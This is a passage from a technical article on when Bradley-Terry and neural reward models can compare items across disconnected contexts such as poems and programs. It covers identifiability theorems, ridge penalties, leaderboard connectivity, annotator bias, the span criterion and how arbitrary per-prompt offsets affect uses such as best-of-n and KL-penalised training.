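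Chen proved that, again with enough labels, maximum likelihood comes close to the best precision any unbiased method could achieve for each pair of items. He also considered items that can be compared only with their neighbours, which is relevant if annotators can compare a poem with a song lyric but not with a program. For $n$ items in a line, if each item's neighbourhood extends at least about $\sqrt{n}$ places, distant items are almost as easy to compare as nearby ones. With 10,000 items, this means roughly 100 places in each direction.

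Han and colleagues removed several technical conditions from earlier work. For a graph with bounded score differences, they proved that with high probability every pair of items satisfies

$$\big|(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) - (r_i - r_j)\big| \lesssim \sqrt{R_{ij} \log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between the two items, $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, and $\lesssim$ means at most, up to a constant factor. They also proved that the error in a gap, divided by $\sqrt{R_{ij}}$, approaches a standard normal distribution if the first term is large enough compared with the second. This justifies using the circuit formula for confidence intervals.

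The theorem requires $\lambda_2$ to grow faster than $(\log n)^2$, which rules out groups connected by only a few labels. If $m$ labels connect two groups of $n/2$ items, $\lambda_2$ is at most $4m/n$, so the condition requires many more cross-context labels than there are items. It also requires every item to appear in many more than $(\log n)^2$ comparisons. For the 320,000 items in HH-RLHF, $(\log n)^2$ is about 160, but most items appear in one comparison.

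These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. The same is true of a result by Bong and Rinaldo, who showed how to predict from the design and the true scores whether Ford's condition will hold. For 320,000 items, their guarantee requires at least about 100 comparisons of each. But for a single link between two well-studied components, ten labels on an evenly matched pair give a finite estimate 99.8 percent of the time. The theorems need stricter conditions because they cover every pair in a large graph at once.

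### Ridge penalties and priors

The previous section showed that, without cross-context labels, a ridge penalty gives the average poem and the average program the same score. The penalty also has a large effect when there are only a few such labels.

Suppose we subtract $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ from the log-likelihood, and that A has beaten D in their only comparison. If we hold the gaps inside each domain at their fitted values, the estimated gap between A and D is 1.3 when $\lambda = 0.1$, 3.0 when $\lambda = 0.01$ and 4.9 when $\lambda = 0.001$. The predicted chance that A would win again is 78, 95 or 99 percent, respectively. The label moves the gap in A's favour, but the size of the gap depends on $\lambda$, which developers usually choose for other reasons. If A instead wins 62 of 100 comparisons with D, all three penalties give a gap within 0.01 of the unpenalised estimate of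 0.49.

A ridge penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior in which the scores are independent and normally distributed around zero. If each score has a prior standard deviation of 1, the difference between the average poem score and the average program score has a prior standard deviation of 0.82. Without cross-context labels, it stays at 0.82 however many comparisons are made within each domain, because those comparisons do not depend on the averages. The full posterior distribution shows this uncertainty, but a single fitted score for each item does not. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* similarly warns that priors can stabilise an estimate but cannot provide evidence about how disconnected components compare.

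### Adding fictitious wins

Another remedy is to add imaginary results to the data. Conner and Grant (2000) proposed giving every item $\varepsilon$ extra wins over every other item, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This always makes the graph strongly connected, but it also adds imaginary ties between items that nobody compared. The method therefore ranks poems against programs even when there is no evidence for such a ranking.

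*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* proposes adding the extra wins only to pairs that someone compared. The resulting estimate is finite and unique exactly when the undirected comparison graph is connected. The method therefore handles one-sided results without adding a relation between disconnected components.

The paper's example has the same structure as two domains with one link. Item 1 beats item 2 in two of three comparisons, item 4 beats item 3 in two of three, and item 1 beats item 4 in their only comparison. Under Conner and Grant's method, item 2 ranks above item 4 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but below it when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The modified method gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3 for all six values of $\varepsilon$ tested, from 0.001 to 2.

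However, the size of the gap still depends on $\varepsilon$. Under the modified method, the score difference between items 1 and 4 is $\log\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 6.9 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 0.4 when $\varepsilon = 2$. The method can rank item 1 above item 4, as the single label already suggested, but it can't determine how far apart they are.

### Disconnected leaderboards

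Chatbot Arena fixes the one constant common to all its scores by convention. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), it assigns the model Mixtral-8x7B a score of 1,114 and places the others relative to it. A single condition like this is enough to fix every score only if the comparison graph is connected.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that removing models from the Arena could disconnect its graph, because models that arrive later cannot meet the retired ones. It counts 47 models that the organisers publicly listed as retired and another 205 that they had almost stopped showing to users. The paper also simulates 2,000 contests among seven models with known abilities, using the Arena's own code to compute the scores. The ranking matched the true abilities when every model could meet every other, but four of the seven models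 were misplaced when limits on which models could meet disconnected the graph.

The simulation shows what would happen on a disconnected leaderboard, but not that the Arena is one. Retiring a model does not delete its old votes, so existing paths remain. A new group of models would be disconnected from the older ones only if none of the new models was ever compared with a model linked to the older ones. More likely, the only connection between generations is a few models with limited overlap, which would make comparisons across generations imprecise.

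*Agent Evaluation Reliability* found a link of this kind in a real leaderboard covering nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. One scaffold appears on eight of the benchmarks. The ninth, Online-Mind2Web, shares a scaffold only with AssistantBench. Leaving out AssistantBench disconnected the scaffold used on Online-Mind2Web from the rest. The overall estimates of how much scaffolds and models matter barely changed, but they pool information from the whole leaderboard and do not measure how that one scaffold compares with the others. The paper also reports which nodes would disconnect the graph if removed.

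Rankings from a connected graph can still be misleading if conditions change. In another simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, model B beats model D 90 percent of the time on one kind of task but only 20 percent of the time on another. The mix of tasks shifts halfway through, and D is removed before the shift. Models A and D then rank lower, and B and C higher, than in a simulation where D is kept. The old votes still link D to the other models, but they measure performance on the earlier mix of tasks.

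### Labeller bias towards one context

The standard errors above assume that annotators' choices vary randomly around the true preference probability. A systematic preference for one context has a different effect. Suppose A is better than D by 0.5 according to the standard that the developer wants to measure, but annotators favour programs for some unrelated reason, such as their neat formatting. If this bias lowers the log-odds of choosing a poem by $\beta$, then

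$$P(A \succ D) = \sigma(r_A - r_D - \beta).$$

The estimated gap converges to $0.5 - \beta$. With $\beta = 1$, A wins only 38 percent of comparisons, and the estimate settles at −0.5. After 100 labels, the standard error is 0.21, so the true gap is about five standard errors from the expected estimate. After 10,000 labels, it is almost fifty standard errors away, so collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

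Other comparisons in the same dataset cannot reveal the bias. It cancels out when annotators compare two programs. It affects every comparison between a poem and a program equally, so adding $\beta$ to all the program scores reproduces the biased choices exactly. Several links between the domains would all give the same wrong offset.

Statisticians can measure some other biases from comparison data. In sport, a common extension of the Bradley-Terry model includes a parameter for home advantage. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* shows that, with its extra fictitious wins, a unique estimate exists if, for every split of the teams into two groups, some team in the first group has played a team in the second at home and some team in the first has played one away. A developer can similarly measure annotators' tendency to prefer whichever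 response appears first, by swapping the order. This approach does not work for an offset that applies to programs, because a program remains a program in every comparison. Fang and colleagues point out more generally that a model can absorb the effect of any fixed property of an item into the item's score. Separating that effect from the rest of the score requires an additional assumption or outside information.

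If annotators have different biases that average out to zero, recruiting more of them makes the offset estimate more precise. Suppose their biases have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the items are evenly matched. With 1,000 labels from five annotators, the standard error of the offset is roughly 0.23, almost all of it due to the choice of annotators. With 1,000 labels from 100 annotators, it is about 0.08. Adding annotators does not remove a bias that they all share.

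## Theory of shared-parameter models: what features can and cannot supply

The proof that each component has its own free constant assumes a tabular model, which has a separate score for each program. Reward models for text are instead neural *shared-parameter models*, in which training cannot raise or lower each program's score independently. Whether the labels determine the offsets between components therefore depends on which features differed between the items that people compared.

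### From item scores to feature weights

Statisticians added features to the Bradley-Terry model long before anyone trained a reward model. According to Sun and colleagues, Springall proposed in 1973 that each score is a weighted sum of the item's measured properties, and later work replaced the weighted sum with smooth curves. If item $i$ has the feature vector $f(i)$ and $w$ is a vector of weights, then

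$$r_i = w \cdot f(i), \qquad P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (f(i) - f(j))\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. It can score an item that nobody has compared, and the number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of items. Bower and Balzano (2020) prove in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* that, under favourable conditions, about $d \log d$ comparisons are enough to estimate the weights of $d$ features, however many items there are.

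Fang and colleagues describe a hybrid in which each item has a free score as well as a contribution from its features. The free scores make the offsets between disconnected parts undetermined again. A pure feature model can determine an offset only because it assumes that the features account for an item's whole score.

### The span criterion

Suppose annotators compared $m$ pairs, and let $d_k$ be the difference between the two feature vectors in pair $k$. With unlimited labels, we could learn $w \cdot d_k$ for every pair. The span of the vectors $d_1, \dots, d_m$ is the set of all their weighted sums $c_1 d_1 + \dots + c_m d_m$. The difference $r_a - r_b$ is identified if and only if $f(a) - f(b)$ lies in this span.

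If it does lie in the span, then

$$r_a - r_b = w \cdot (f(a) - f(b)) = c_1 (w \cdot d_1) + \dots + c_m (w \cdot d_m),$$

and the labels reveal every term on the right. If it doesn't, we can split $f(a) - f(b)$ into a part inside the span and a nonzero part $v$ perpendicular to it. Replacing $w$ with $w + tv$ changes none of the compared probabilities, because $v \cdot d_k = 0$ for every pair. But it changes $r_a - r_b$ by $t|v|^2$, and $t$ can be any real number.

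Bower and Balzano prove the corresponding condition for the whole weight vector $w$, which is identified if and only if the feature differences span the entire space. Otherwise, they point out, we cannot bound the error in the part of $w$ perpendicular to the span. The reward difference between two particular items may still be identified when some weights are not.

The tabular result is a special case. Give item $i$ a feature vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The feature differences are then the rows of the incidence matrix $B$, and their span is the set of vectors whose entries sum to zero within each component. The difference between the feature vectors of $a$ and $b$ is in this span only if both items are in the same component. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) also derive the tabular case this way. For general features, let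 $F$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $f(i)$. The feature differences are the rows of $BF$, and the number of free directions is $d$ minus the rank of $BF$.

With the right features, a disconnected graph can leave no offset free. Suppose a score depends only on an item's number of errors and its length in hundreds of words. Annotators compare two poems that differ by one error, and the poem with fewer errors wins 73 percent of the time. They also compare two programs that differ by a hundred words, and the shorter one wins 56 percent of the time. The feature differences, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, span the plane, so the win rates determine both weights, which are about −1 per error and −0.25 per hundred words. A poem with one error and 200 words must then score 2.5 higher than a program with three errors and 400 words, which gives the poem a 92 percent chance of winning. Since nobody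 compared a poem with a program, this conclusion assumes that an error lowers the score by the same amount in both and that nothing besides errors and length affects the score.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour instead of comparisons, has a similar result. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a simulated firm with 400 possible states, whose reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. Once these three features are known, the behaviour satisfies a rank condition that makes the reward exactly identifiable. As in the example of errors and length, this requires knowing in advance that the features are enough.

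### A quality feature and an "is code" feature

Now describe each item by its quality $q$ and by a feature $c$ that equals 1 for programs and 0 for poems. Suppose the true quality weight is 1, and call the other weight $w_c$, so that

$$r = q + w_c\, c.$$

The value of $c$ is the same for any two poems and for any two programs, so every comparison within a domain has a feature difference of the form $(\Delta q, 0)$. These comparisons fix the quality weight at 1 but do not constrain $w_c$. A poem of quality 3 and a program of quality 2 have a feature difference of $(1, -1)$, which lies outside the span of the within-domain differences.

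| Code weight $w_c$ | Score of the poem, $q = 3$ | Score of the program, $q = 2$ | Chance that the poem wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 27% |

All three rows fit the labels equally well. A ridge penalty on the weights sets $w_c$ to 0, so the model ranks the poem above the program. If the true value is 2, that ranking is wrong. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons rather than by its raw scores, but held-out comparisons within each domain would not reveal this mistake.

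The ranking we get from the ridge penalty also depends on how we write the features. Suppose we replace $q$ with $q' = q + 2c$ and keep $c$ as it is. The set of available reward functions stays the same, because any weighted sum of $q$ and $c$ is also a weighted sum of $q'$ and $c$. Comparisons within a domain again fix the weight of the quality feature at 1, and the ridge penalty again sets the weight of $c$ to 0. But the reward is now $q + 2c$, which ranks the program higher and so reverses the earlier ranking, although the data and the penalty are unchanged. The features a neural network learns in pretraining can affect offsets in the same way. Its internal measure of quality may already place programs higher or lower than poems, and comparisons within each domain do not correct that.

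Features greatly reduce the number of cross-context labels needed. One pair of a poem and a program adds $(1, -1)$ to the span, which then fills the plane. If the quality weight is known and the true code weight is 2, a hundred labels on this pair estimate $w_c$ with a standard error of about 0.23. That estimate determines the gap between every poem and every program, however many prompts there are. In the tabular model, connecting the prompts of HH-RLHF took about 1.6 million labels. The reduction depends on the assumption that a single number describes how all programs compare with all poems of the same quality.

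Sometimes two responses to the same prompt also differ in the code feature. For example, one answer to a question about reversing a list might contain code while another explains the method in prose. If $c$ records whether a response contains code, this pair helps identify $w_c$ without any cross-context label. However, the estimate then measures how much people like code in answers to programming questions. The model uses the same number to compare a sorting program with a poem about rain, and the labels cannot be used to check whether it applies there.

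Such an estimate may also be imprecise if the feature rarely differs between compared items. Suppose only 50 of 10,000 comparisons pair a response containing code with one that doesn't. Even if each of those choices is close to 50–50 and quality is unrelated to the use of code, the standard error of $w_c$ is about 0.28. The error bound that Bower and Balzano prove includes a factor $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how much the compared pairs differ in the direction where they differ least. In this example, $\lambda$ is at most 0.005.

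### Rewards summed over trajectory segments

The same criterion applies to clips of robot behaviour. If the reward at each step is $w \cdot f(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action, then the score of a segment is

$$\sum_t w \cdot f(s_t, a_t) = w \cdot \sum_t f(s_t, a_t).$$

A segment is therefore an item whose feature vector is the sum of its steps' feature vectors. The reward gap between two segments is identified if the difference between their feature vectors lies in the span of the feature differences for the pairs that annotators compared.

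Suppose a robot works in a kitchen and a workshop, and the features are its progress at each step and an indicator for each room. The features summed over a clip are total progress, steps spent in the kitchen and steps spent in the workshop. Two ten-step clips from the same room differ only in total progress, so comparing such clips within each room doesn't determine the difference between the two room weights. That difference adds up over the steps of a clip. If it is 0.2 per step, a ten-step kitchen clip and a ten-step workshop clip with equal progress differ by 2 in total reward.

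Unlike responses to separate prompts, trajectories can connect contexts, because a robot can walk from one room to another. Suppose two clips start in the same kitchen. In one, the robot spends seven steps in the kitchen and three in the workshop. In the other, it spends four in the kitchen and six in the workshop. The difference in room steps is $(3, -3)$, so the comparison helps to identify the reward gap between the rooms even though both clips have the same starting state.

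Comparing clips of different lengths would provide another connection. Ten kitchen steps and eight kitchen steps differ by $(2, 0)$, so comparing them gives direct information about the kitchen's weight. A similar pair from the workshop would do the same for the workshop's weight. This works only if annotators treat the missing steps as worth exactly zero. The usual method avoids such pairs, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) assume in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that compared segments have equal length.

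The per-step constant that cancels out of equal-length comparisons can still change what a robot should do. If a task ends when the robot reaches a goal and each step earns −1, a two-step route scores −2 and a ten-step route scores −10. Adding 2 to every step makes these totals 2 and 10, so the longer route becomes better. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on summed reward are not guaranteed to identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour when trajectories from a state can have different lengths.

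Summing the features is also an assumption about how people judge clips. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that a regret model predicted them better. In that model, people judge a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. If people judge clips this way, the summed features are the wrong ones for the criterion.

### How training picks an offset in a neural network

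A small change in a neural network's parameters has an approximately linear effect on its score, even though the score is not a weighted sum of fixed features. Han, Goyal and Ma therefore replace the feature difference with the gradient of the score difference, which measures how the gap between two items' scores responds to a small change in each parameter. Changing the parameters in a direction perpendicular to all these gradients leaves the score gap between every compared pair unchanged to first order.

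One of their simulations describes a prompt by four numbers, a response by another four, and their interaction by the four products of corresponding numbers, making 12 features. Two responses to the same prompt have identical prompt features, so comparisons within prompts provide no information about the four prompt weights. The other eight weights are enough to choose between responses to the same prompt, which was the purpose of the simulation. But responses to different prompts generally differ in their prompt features too, so the comparisons don't identify the difference in their rewards.

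In the linear model we can work out exactly where gradient descent leaves the undetermined weights. When the winner and loser of a comparison have feature difference $d$, the update is proportional to

$$\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d)\big)\, d.$$

Every update is a multiple of a compared difference, so the part of $w$ perpendicular to the span never changes. In the example of poems and programs, if $w_c$ starts at 0.3, it ends at 0.3 whatever the annotators choose. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would eventually bring it to zero, but this can take a long time. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a weight decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, a typical implementation shrinks $w_c$ by only about 0.1 percent.

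When domains share layers, training on one can change the offset between them. Suppose a network with parameters $a$ and $k$ computes the score $a(q + kc)$, where $q$ is quality and $c$ is 1 for programs and 0 for poems. Comparisons within a domain depend only on $a$. If $a$ starts at 0.5 and $k$ at 0.4, programs start with a bonus of $ak = 0.2$ over poems of equal quality. Training on poems alone can raise $a$ to 1 to fit the labels while leaving $k$ at 0.4, which doubles the bonus for programs to 0.4.

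A nonlinear formula can seem to identify an offset from comparisons within domains. Suppose the score is $(q + kc)^2$. The scores of programs of quality 2 and 1 then differ by $3 + 2k$. If the labels show a gap of 5, then $k = 1$, so a program of quality 2 scores 9 and ties with a poem of quality 3. But the same labels fit equally well if poems score $q^2$ and programs score $q^2 + 2q + m$, for any number $m$. The original formula assumes $m = 1$. A network flexible enough to represent all these alternatives leaves the offset undetermined, as does the linear model with an "is code" feature.

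More generally, if a network can represent the true reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, adding that term does not change the loss. Han, Goyal and Ma note that when several solutions minimise the loss, the optimiser and the starting point determine which one training approaches. Their theorems avoid this problem by assuming a unique solution. In the tabular case, the rewards of the responses to each prompt must sum to zero. This convention is harmless when a language model only has to choose among responses to a prompt, but it gives every prompt the same average reward.

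Their paper concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO still implies a reward,

$$r(x, y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ to prompt $x$ before and after training, and $\tau$ is a positive constant. The probabilities for each prompt must sum to one, which removes the freedom to shift its rewards. But this does not tell us how good the responses to one prompt are compared with those to another. If all possible responses to a prompt are equally good, the ideal trained model leaves their probabilities unchanged, so each has an implied reward of zero. This is true whether they are all excellent or all useless.

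### When shared features give the right answer

A network learns the right offset if the features that make one response better than another within a prompt also explain, with the same weights, the differences between prompts. This is plausible for some features, such as factual errors and ignored instructions, which make a response worse on many kinds of prompt and often vary among responses to the same prompt. If these features accounted for all the differences in quality, a network could learn their weights from same-prompt data and use them to compare a poem with a program.

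Other features, such as a prompt's length, topic and difficulty, are the same for every response to that prompt. If a prompt is so hard that every response fails, same-prompt labels show only which failed response people prefer. The model can score the whole group low only by using features it has learned elsewhere. Prompt-level features can affect scores in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that released reward models give lower average scores to responses to longer prompts.

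People may also weigh the same feature differently depending on what they are comparing. Bower and Balzano analyse judgements about which of two US legislative districts has a more compact shape. People chose district A over B every time, B over C 67 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent of the time. If each district had one fixed score, A should have beaten C at least as reliably as it beat B. Bower and Balzano suggest that people rely on the features that differ most within a pair. If so, a quality weight estimated from pairs of poems might not apply when people compare a poem with a program, because different features would stand out.

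### Sun, Shen and Ton's convergence theorem

Sun and colleagues offer the most direct theoretical defence of neural reward models. They prove that a network can learn preference probabilities from sparse comparisons, and conclude that its rewards converge to the true ones "up to an additive constant". If this held for ordinary data, where each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, one constant would apply to the whole dataset and rewards would be comparable across prompts.

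The theorem assumes a known embedding, which converts each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The true reward must be a smooth function of this embedding. The network must satisfy conditions on its size and weights, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. Preference probabilities close to 0 or 1 must be rare among the compared pairs.

Under these conditions, the theorem bounds the average discrepancy between the true probabilities $p$ and the predicted probabilities $\hat p$:

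$$R_B = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} p_k \min\Big(B, \log\frac{p_k}{\hat p_k}\Big)\Big].$$

The sum covers the two possible outcomes of a comparison, and the constant $B$ limits how much any one outcome can contribute. Apart from logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, the bound shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s + d}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ measures the smoothness of the reward, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how rare lopsided pairs are. This can be very slow. With $s = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and a 100-dimensional embedding, the exponent is −1/26, so halving the bound takes about 67 million times as many comparisons.

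For offsets, the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the important part of the formula. It averages over pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. If the two responses in each training pair share a prompt, a small $R_B$ means that predictions are accurate for pairs of that kind, but not necessarily for other pairs.

As a counterexample, suppose one coordinate of the embedding, $c$, is 1 for code and 0 otherwise, and consider two possible true rewards, $r$ and $r + 2c$. Both are smooth functions of the embedding, and both give the same probability for every same-prompt pair because the two responses have the same $c$. They therefore satisfy the same assumptions and generate the same data. But they differ by 2 on the gap between any poem and any program, so no method can converge to the right answer in both cases.

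Let $h$ be a function of the embedding that takes equal values on the two items in every compared pair. Adding $h$ to the reward changes no label probability, so rewards are identified up to one constant only if every such $h$ that the model allows is constant. This is the same argument as the one about paths in the comparison graph, except that two items with the same embedding now count as one and so can connect different prompts. An embedding that discarded all information about the prompt might create many such connections, but it could not represent a reward that depends on whether the response answers the question.

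Sun and colleagues describe their data as pairs of responses to the same prompt, but they remark that the theory does not require the prompts to match. The theorem's implications for rewards depend on which kind of pair we use. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training pairs compare responses to different prompts, the average discrepancy on those pairs is at most $R_B/\varepsilon$. If 1 percent do, the bound is $100R_B$, which still goes to zero as the data grow. The guarantee covers only the kinds of cross-prompt pairs that occur in training, so comparing poems from different prompts would not show how poems compare with programs.

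Sun and colleagues' corollary about reward differences holds only in "a large subset of the embedding space", and converting an error in probability into an error in reward multiplies it by roughly $1/(p(1-p))$. This factor is 4 when the two items are equally likely to win, but about 101 when one wins 99 percent of the time. They conclude that compared items should be fairly close in reward. They also trained reward models on cross-prompt labels, which tests whether such labels help in practice rather than whether same-prompt labels are enough.

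### Is comparison across domains "not grounded"?

Kaufmann and colleagues call cross-domain comparison "not grounded" in an appendix on identifiability. They acknowledge that reward models use features instead of free scores, but argue that the classical results still apply in a modified form, so that comparisons are meaningful only between "items or features connected by similar training comparisons". They discuss this briefly and do not prove it.

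The span criterion shows when they are right. If a model can give programs a separate bonus and all comparisons are within domains, the labels do not determine that bonus. But in the example with errors and length, the labels do determine how poems compare with programs, although nobody compared the two. The mention of connected features allows for this case. Large language models can easily tell a poem from a program, so a reward model built on one can probably represent a separate bonus for each. The labels alone would then not determine how the two compare, even if features from pretraining happened to provide a good guess.

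The same appendix gives a reason to expect such guesses to be better than arbitrary. Neural networks tend to compute smooth functions, so if item $a$ scores higher than $b$, and $c$ is very similar to $b$, the network will tend to score $a$ higher than $c$ too. In one set of Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, each item had 20 random attributes and the true score was a fixed function of them. After training on 50 comparisons, a Bradley-Terry network predicted gaps whose sizes correlated at 0.53 with the true sizes. If no item appeared twice, the comparison graph had 50 components, and a tabular model could not have predicted any gap between them. But the simulation paired items at random from a single population, so all 20 attributes varied within pairs, unlike an attribute such as "is code" that is the same for both items in every comparison.

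Smoothness can limit the offset between two domains without determining it. Suppose the true reward changes by at most 5 per unit of distance in the embedding. If a poem and a song lyric are 0.1 apart, their rewards differ by at most 0.5, and comparisons within each domain then put similar limits on every other gap between poems and lyrics. If the closest poem and program are one unit apart, their rewards can differ by up to 5, so the poem's chance of being preferred could be anywhere from 0.7 to 99.3 percent.

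Intermediate contexts can narrow this range. If four jumps of 0.1 lead from poems to programs through lyrics and other kinds of text, and comparisons within each context determine the reward difference between the end of one jump and the start of the next, the total uncertainty is at most 2 in either direction. This still assumes that the reward changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Labels within each domain can show how quickly the reward changes there, but they cannot rule out a sudden change between domains.

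## Analysis of decisions: when a wrong offset changes the outcome

A reward model with arbitrary offsets can still be good enough for some uses. Skalse and colleagues give a general test: the data are sufficient for a use if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. When the labels only compare responses to the same prompt, the test is whether the result stays the same after adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt $x$ to the scores.

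Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sort six uses of reward models this way. The table below extends their list, and its last column shows what happens if we instead multiply each prompt's scores by its own positive factor $a(x)$.

| Use of the scores | Effect of adding $c(x)$ | Effect of multiplying by $a(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None | None |
| Comparing two language models by mean reward on the same prompts | None | Can change the winner |
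| Training a language model with a KL penalty | None on the optimum, but can make training noisier | Changes how far the model moves on each prompt |
| Giving extra samples to the prompts with the largest expected gain | None | Can change the split |
| Best-of-n using the lowest score from several reward models | Can change the winner if the models have different offsets | Can change the winner if the models have different factors |
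| Pooled selection | Can change the kept set | Can change the kept set |
| One score threshold for all prompts | Can change which responses pass, and how many | Can change which responses pass, and how many |
| Choosing which prompts to answer | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| An agent choosing which context to enter | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |

### Best-of-n and mean reward

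Best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt. Since

$$r(x, y_1) + c(x) > r(x, y_2) + c(x) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r(x, y_1) > r(x, y_2),$$

the same response wins whatever the offset. Accuracy on same-prompt comparisons doesn't change either.

Developers also use reward models to compare whole language models. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to prompt $x$. If prompt $x$ occurs with probability $p(x)$, the policy's mean reward is

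$$J(\pi) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

The response probabilities for each prompt sum to 1, so adding $c(x)$ to the scores changes $J(\pi)$ by $\sum_x p(x) c(x)$. This amount is the same for every policy, so their ranking stays the same.

The proof requires both policies to face the same prompts. If one faces the distribution $p$ and the other faces $q$, the difference between their mean rewards changes by

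$$\sum_x \big(p(x) - q(x)\big)\, c(x).$$

Suppose one model answers 80 percent poetry prompts and 20 percent programming prompts, and another answers the reverse. Adding 3 to every program's score then raises the second model's average score by 1.8 more than the first's.

### Training with a KL penalty

A policy trained only to maximise a learned reward tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For one prompt, the objective is

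$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and the KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ sampled from $\pi$. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

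The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies both $Z(x)$ and every term $e^{r/\beta}$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels.

For example, suppose the reference policy writes two poems with equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy writes the first with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73. With scores of 4 and 3, the probability is $e^4/(e^4+e^3)$, which is the same.

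A real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, but the mean-reward argument still applies because the penalty doesn't involve the reward. The offset changes the objective by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy the network can represent stays the best.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, relies on this fact. It calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The labels therefore leave only this function undetermined, and the optimal policy doesn't depend on it. DPO's implied reward is the member of each equivalence class with $Z(x) = 1$, so the best achievable value of the penalised objective, $\beta \log Z(x)$, is zero for every prompt.

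### When an offset matters within one prompt

The proofs above use the scores directly. If a developer first puts them through a nonlinear formula, the offset may no longer cancel.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends training on $\log \sigma(r)$ instead of $r$, so that improving a poor response counts for more than improving one that is already good. Two responses with scores of 1 and 0 then differ by 0.38, but adding 3 to both scores reduces the difference to 0.03. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both responses the same probability, the best policy picks the better response 98 percent of the time in the first case and 58 percent in the second. The paper subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the formula, which cancels $c(x)$. The choice of reference still matters, because it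 determines which responses count as already good.

A similar problem arises when developers combine several reward models by taking each response's lowest score, so that one model's mistake is less likely to make a bad response win. Suppose model 1 gives responses A and B scores of 2 and 1, and model 2 gives them 0 and 1. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If we add 5 to both of model 2's scores, neither model's ranking changes, but the lowest scores become 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins.

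*Helping or Herding?* (2023) identifies this problem and adds a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several reward estimates. It also pulls the scores towards zero, so that arbitrary offsets don't look like real disagreement. Like the ridge penalty discussed earlier, these penalties make the models' offsets agree without making them correct.

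### Noisier training and per-prompt baselines

Even an offset that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can make it harder to find. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, samples a response $y$ and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The offset contributes $c(x) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each update. The average of this contribution over possible responses is

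$$c(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0,$$

since the probabilities always sum to 1. But the contribution from a single sample usually isn't zero.

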